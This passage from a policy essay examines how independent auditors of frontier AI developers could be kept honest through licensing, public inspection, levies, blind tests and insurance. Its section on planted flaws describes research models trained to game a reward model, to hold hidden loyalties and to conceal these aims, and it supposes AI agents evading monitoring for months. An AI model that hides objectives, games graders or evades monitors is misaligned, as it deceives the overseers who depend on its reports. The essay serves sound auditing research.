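Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that received certification would be protected from some lawsuits over what other people did with their models. Ball worries that courts would otherwise set AI policy case by case, with unpredictable results.

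California's SB 813, which failed, combined these ideas. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025 with the support of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies for three years at a time. Developers certified by these bodies would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The attorney general would have considered each body's independence from the AI industry and could have withdrawn approval if the body lost it.

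Critics object that developers would still choose and pay their certifier, as AI Frontiers argued in the article mentioned at the start. Legal protection worsens the problem because it gives developers a stronger reason to want a certificate, whether or not their models are safe. Buyers of tax shelters wanted friendly legal opinions for much the same reason.

Supporters reply that a certifier that issues a lenient certificate risks losing its licence. Suppose a certifier makes a profit of $2 million a year from each of four developers, and one of them will leave unless it gets a certificate it doesn't deserve. Refusing costs the certifier $2 million a year. Agreeing keeps that money but risks all $8 million if the government finds out and withdraws the licence. Ignoring reputation and conscience, leniency is more profitable if the chance of losing the licence is below 25%, or below 1/*n*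 for a certifier with *n* equally valuable clients.

A 10% chance of losing its licence would therefore be enough to deter a certifier with ten clients. A certifier with a single client would gain from leniency unless it was certain to be caught, because it would lose all its business by refusing anyway. Licensing works better if the government can also impose large fines, since these don't depend on how many clients the certifier has. It would also help if every developer lost its legal protection when its certifier lost its licence, because developers would then have a reason to avoid certifiers known for leniency.

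All of this depends on the government detecting lenient certificates. The threat of losing their own certification did little to keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest, because the regulator seldom looked closely at their reports. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government can look for leniency on harms that happen often, such as fraud committed with AI tools, by comparing the rate of harm among developers that use different certifiers. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no rates to compare, so the government would have to judge certifiers by how they work.

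Licensing also leaves some room for opinion shopping, because developers can still choose the most lenient certifier that meets any minimum standard the licence sets.

Connecticut's pilot of licensed verifiers could provide some evidence on this. Officials could assign a second verifier to a random sample of cases, without telling the first in advance, to measure how far verifiers chosen by developers favour their clients. Without such checks, a pilot would show whether developers are willing to buy certificates, but little about whether those certificates can be trusted.

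### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a public "auditor of auditors". It could have much the same powers over AI assessors as the PCAOB has over audit firms, including setting standards for evidence and independence and inspecting a sample of audits. This body would fill the last column of the table, which has the fewest entries, and could provide the supervision that an IVO scheme needs.

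Public inspection improved financial audits even though companies still chose and paid their auditors. Public inspection of AI audits could therefore begin before the more contentious question of who should select the assessor is settled, but it would probably not stop developers from shopping for favorable opinions.

PCAOB inspectors work from the auditor's files, which American rules require firms to keep for seven years. AI audits would be harder to inspect in this respect, because an AI assessor may have few records to keep. Transluce is working with equipment that OpenAI provides, and METR has reached conclusions from internal evidence that it could not publish. If the records of a test stay with the developer, an inspector who arrives a year later may find no evidence to check the report against. A law creating the overseer would have to make assessors or developers keep those records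 and give inspectors the right to see them, including trade secrets and details of dangerous abilities. The overseer would also need strict security, because its records from every leading developer would attract thieves.

The overseer would also need protection from the companies. A compulsory levy like the PCAOB's would prevent a developer from withholding money after an unwelcome finding, but it would not protect the overseer from politicians. Developers also have more to offer a government than accounting firms do, since governments want AI models for defence and economic growth. An overseer whose members served long fixed terms and had to publish their findings would be harder to pressure, but a government could still replace most of its board in a single year, as recently happened at the PCAOB.

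## Which fixes could work with few AI developers and few qualified auditors?

Thousands of listed companies buy financial audits, so a large accounting firm can lose a client without losing much of its income. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, usually to 10 or 15% of its fees. An assessor that earned all its income in equal parts from the six companies in the White House accord would get almost 17% from each and exceed either limit. It could also work for smaller AI companies, or regulators could set a higher limit, but that would leave each developer with more influence over the assessor.

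There are also few people to do the work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March with one person working for three weeks. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

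Demand for assessors is about to grow. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It also reports that in September California enacted a version of SB 813 that lets organisations apply for official status as independent verification organisations but doesn't make developers use them.

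Other differences from accounting make assessors' mistakes harder to catch. Much of the evidence is secret. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a review that takes ten weeks may describe a model the company has already replaced. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. And events may never show that a developer understated the risk of a catastrophe.

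One advantage of AI is that researchers can copy a model, hide a flaw in the copy and see whether an auditor finds it, which nobody can do with a company.

| Structural fix | What helps it in AI | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Outsiders can keep track of a small number of developers and assessors | Readers can't see much of the evidence, so they don't know how far to discount an opinion |
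| Bans on other services | Some leading assessors are nonprofits that sell little else | Developers also want advice from the same few experts |
| Rotation | Some assessors already know more than one developer | There may be only two or three qualified replacements, and each needs time to learn the developer's systems |
| Public inspection | Inspectors could examine every important assessment instead of a sample | Inspectors need scarce skills and access to secret records |
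| Back-checks | A second team can test an exact copy of the model | The developer may replace the model before the second team finishes |
| Outside selection and payment | A few large developers are easy to identify and charge | There are few assessors to choose from, and developers still control access |
| Liability and insurance | The largest developers can afford high premiums | Catastrophes are rare, possibly enormous and hard to price |

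Auditor rotation looks the least promising. The evidence for it in accounting was mixed, and a shortage of qualified auditors makes it harder to carry out. Public inspection has better evidence behind it, and is easier with only a few developers to inspect.

### Who else could pay?

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to the client-pays model. Insurers could pay for audits, or businesses that use AI in high-risk work could. A regulator could run a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy to an independent body. Brundage and colleagues find insurers and regulators the most promising, because both have more reason to want an accurate answer, but they don't recommend a particular alternative because there is so little evidence. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the companies in the White House accord to hire their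 own auditors.

Philanthropy already pays for some of this work, but donors can have conflicts of interest too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that includes METR and Transluce, for its members' ties to the AI industry through donors and former employees. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the forum's independence standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. AVERI, the nonprofit where Miles Brundage works, has accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune (2026).

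*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics attack evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. An assessor might be too harsh if its donors fear AI, or too lenient if they own shares in a developer. Neither group of critics has shown that donors changed a finding, but developers can use such ties to dismiss criticism.

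A government could also choose the assessor and charge the developer. Kalkar and colleagues point out that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to undergo an outside review, appoint the reviewer and make the firm pay. This arrangement would suit an industry with few companies, because it needs no permanent fund. American drug companies similarly pay fees towards the official review of their products, and can't take an application to a more lenient regulator. But a government that wants powerful AI for its own purposes may not want a strict assessor.

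Businesses that buy AI could demand audits too. They have good reason to want accurate information about a model's reliability, but less reason to pay for tests of dangers that would mostly affect other people.

### What a levy could buy

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. At the time, this would have cost each company about $10 million to $50 million a year.

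If six developers together spent $300 billion a year, the levy would raise $150 million. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a fund like this should have five separate budgets. They don't suggest amounts, but the fund might divide the money as follows.

| Budget | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | $90 million | First reviews of developers and their models |
| Protected reserve | $30 million | Repeat tests and reviews after incidents |
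| Methods and new assessors | $15 million | Training, better tests and grants to new organisations |
| Administration | $10 million | Assigning work, security, appeals and oversight of the fund |
| Public reporting | $5 million | Publishing overall findings |

If each assessor costs $500,000 a year, including computing power and security, the first budget would pay for 180 people, or 30 per developer. That would be a large share of the people who do this work today, so the fund would probably run short of people before money. In a year without serious incidents, the reserve could pay to repeat a third of the assessments.

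The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a small precedent, a fund of more than $10 million that four developers and several philanthropists set up in 2023 and an outside institute ran at first. The fund pays for research, though, and contributions are voluntary. Under a voluntary levy, a developer that paid $50 million of the $150 million could threaten to withdraw a third of the budget. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes companies pay in advance.

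Paying several years in advance helps only while the money lasts. Meta gave $130 million over six years to an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions. Meta can't take the money back, but the board depends on Meta for further funding.

Capital spending is also an imperfect basis for a levy, because some developers rent much of their computing power. Trout (2024) proposes charging for each training run according to the computing power it uses, though he would use the money for insurance.

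Even under a compulsory levy, developers would have some influence. They would still control much of the access to their models, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) warns that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Kalkar and colleagues would also let a developer challenge its assigned assessor by showing a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. This is fair, but if only three assessors are qualified, a developer that gets two of them rejected has effectively chosen the third.

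Assessors would also have a new reason to please the committee that assigns their work. The officials who appoint that committee and approve its budget could pressure it, as the recent changes at the PCAOB show. Established assessors might push for entry rules that keep out competitors. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit these risks with fixed terms and published rules, and by letting companies and assessors advise on the rules but not vote on assignments. They would also pay assessors for completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

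### How accurate are the assessors?

To reward accuracy, a fund has to measure it, which it could do by having a second team repeat some of the work. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask developers to let in several evaluation organisations and encourage those organisations to report where their conclusions differ. But if the developer picks all the evaluators, they may all favour the developer. A fund could assign the second team at random and compare its findings with those of the team the developer chose.

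With so few developers, this comparison would take time. Suppose 20 pairs of teams each rate a developer's safeguards out of ten, and the differences between paired ratings have a standard deviation of two points. The average difference would have a standard error of 0.45 points (2/√20), so the fund could reliably detect only a lean of more than about one point. Two teams could also agree and both be wrong. Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluators often share professional circles and ideas about risk with each other and developers' staff.

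Incident records are another way to check assessors' work. If an assessor approves a developer's monitoring and the developer later finds that its AI agents had been evading it for months, the assessor should have to explain what it missed. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends a national database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's database of safety reports. But a developer that searches its records carefully will find more incidents and may look worse than one that doesn't search. Companies also have reasons to hide incidents. The Institute for Law and AI recounts that most organisations kept cyberattacks quiet when they could, because they feared lawsuits and reputational damage.

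Assessors could also make forecasts about events that happen fairly often, such as whether somebody will get past a new model's safeguards within a month. A common way to score these is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If events of a certain kind happen with probability *p* and the assessor always forecasts *q*, the average score is

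*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Lower scores are better, and an assessor gets the lowest score on average by forecasting the true probability. Suppose an assessor gives each of 50 unrelated problems a 10% chance, and 15 of them occur. If the forecasts were right, the chance of 15 or more occurring would be less than one in 1,000. This would show that the assessor was too optimistic, but not whether a conflict of interest was the cause.

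Forecasts about disasters can also be scored if enough similar systems are running. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that in the 1970s American insurers expected a serious nuclear incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report estimated once in 20,000. Over 1,000 such years, the insurers' estimate implies a 92% chance of at least one serious incident and the government's a 5% chance. The insurers proved much closer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and this is one favourable example, but it shows that experts can sometimes estimate a rare risk with little data.

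### Finding planted flaws

Blind tests on models with planted flaws measure accuracy more directly, because the organisers know the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to have a hidden aim. During training, AI developers often score a model's answers with an automated grader, called a reward model, and these graders have mistaken preferences. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about 52 such preferences, including one for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It began to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the grader. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

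Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study its internal workings and training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, but most outside assessors of real models have access more like the fourth team's. The test may have been easier than a real investigation, because teams with access to the training data could find the invented documents there.

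*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) expanded the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

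The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting with the model and 58% of the time with its best tool, which used another AI model to generate many varied prompts. Tools for examining the model's internal workings did less well, although internal access seemed important in the earlier test. The agent was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and often failed to use good evidence that its tools produced. Human experts or stronger models might do better with the same access.

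Scores on such tests depend heavily on how the organisers plant the flaws. With its best tool, the agent found 87% of the flaws in one group of models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but it did much worse on models trained on examples of the behaviour. An organiser could therefore make an assessor look good by choosing easy models.

Having ten guesses also let the agent make false accusations without penalty, and every model had a flaw to find. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the investigator must consider that the model may have no planted flaw, so researchers can count false alarms. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven reliably showed their planted behaviour, so an assessor who found nothing wrong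 with one of the other six might have been right.

A few tests are not enough to rank assessors. An assessor who finds eight of ten planted flaws could have a true success rate between 44% and 97%. If the assessor finds 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%.

These tests measure skill, but they don't show whether an assessor would report a flaw to a paying client. Testing that requires the assessor to believe the assignment is real. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding some tests among evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do. A fund could ask a developer to supply an altered copy of a model, but the developer might warn an assessor it liked, much as PCAOB staff tipped off KPMG about inspections. The fund could also plant mistakes in a risk report, such as counting missing survey answers as "no". This would be cheaper than training a flawed model and would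 test whether assessors read the evidence carefully.

### Could insurers do better?

Lawsuits against assessors would probably do little to protect the public from a catastrophe, because a small nonprofit assessor could pay only a tiny share of the damage. Compulsory insurance, which AI Frontiers recommends, would put an insurer's capital at risk instead.

Suppose an insurer agrees to pay $1 billion if a developer causes a disaster. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, the insurer must charge at least $10 million a year to cover its expected losses. If it accepts the developer's claim that the chance is 0.1% and charges $1 million, it will lose $9 million a year on average. The insurer therefore has good reason to hire a strict assessor. It can also refuse to insure a developer that won't meet safety standards.

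Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, made a similar proposal after Enron collapsed. Companies would insure their shareholders against losses from false accounts, and the insurer would hire and pay the auditor. Companies would also publish their premiums, so investors could tell from a high premium that the insurer had doubts. The idea never came into wide use, so there is no good evidence on whether it would have improved audits. Insurers can learn from past cases of false accounts, but there have been too few AI catastrophes for them to do the same.

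The rarity of catastrophes also weakens the insurer's incentive. An insurer that charged too little could easily go ten years without a claim while taking customers from more careful competitors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business. Developers could then shop for a lenient insurer, much as companies shop for a lenient auditor.

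Many insurers would rather not cover AI at all. CSIS cites a report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. Tech Policy Press reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were among the companies that had sought such limits, and that another insurer considered AI too much of a "black box". Many of these limits concern businesses that use AI rather than catastrophes caused by developers, but they show that insurers are uncomfortable even with more ordinary risks.

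Developers can't buy enough insurance to cover a major disaster. OpenAI could reportedly buy only about $300 million of cover. Trout (2026) puts the worldwide cost of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, at roughly $10 billion, so OpenAI's insurers would pay about 3% of a loss that size. An insurer whose payments stop at $300 million has little reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. A fault in one widely used model could also harm thousands of insured businesses at once, whereas insurers usually rely on most customers not claiming at the same time.

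Insurers have little data for setting prices, and past losses may be of little use in predicting losses from the next generation of models. Trout replies that insurers can test AI systems cheaply, and that even crude premiums would discourage developers from taking on too much risk if they rose with the scale of a developer's work. But a premium based only on scale gives a developer no reason to make its models safer.

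Liability law also limits what insurance can do. According to Noema, a developer is generally liable only if the victim can prove it failed to take a well-established precaution. If a developer is unlikely to lose in court, its insurer has little to fear from unsafe models and may find it cheaper to pay for good lawyers. After some cyberattacks, insurers' lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout would therefore make developers liable for certain catastrophes even when nobody can prove they were careless.

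Trout also proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would want the mutual to assess its competitors strictly. American nuclear operators already use a mutual for some of their risks. But if only six developers owned the insurer, they could agree to assess one another leniently. If developers refused to form a mutual, Trout suggests that the government could make insurance compulsory and have insurers provide it through a joint company. He would not let a developer meet this requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

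Some losses would be too large even for a mutual. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure these losses and charge developers for each training run according to its risk. CSIS also suggests preparing a government backstop, modelled on the one for nuclear accidents. If the government charged too little, taxpayers would subsidise dangerous work. It would therefore need accurate assessments of each developer, and would have to decide who should carry them out.
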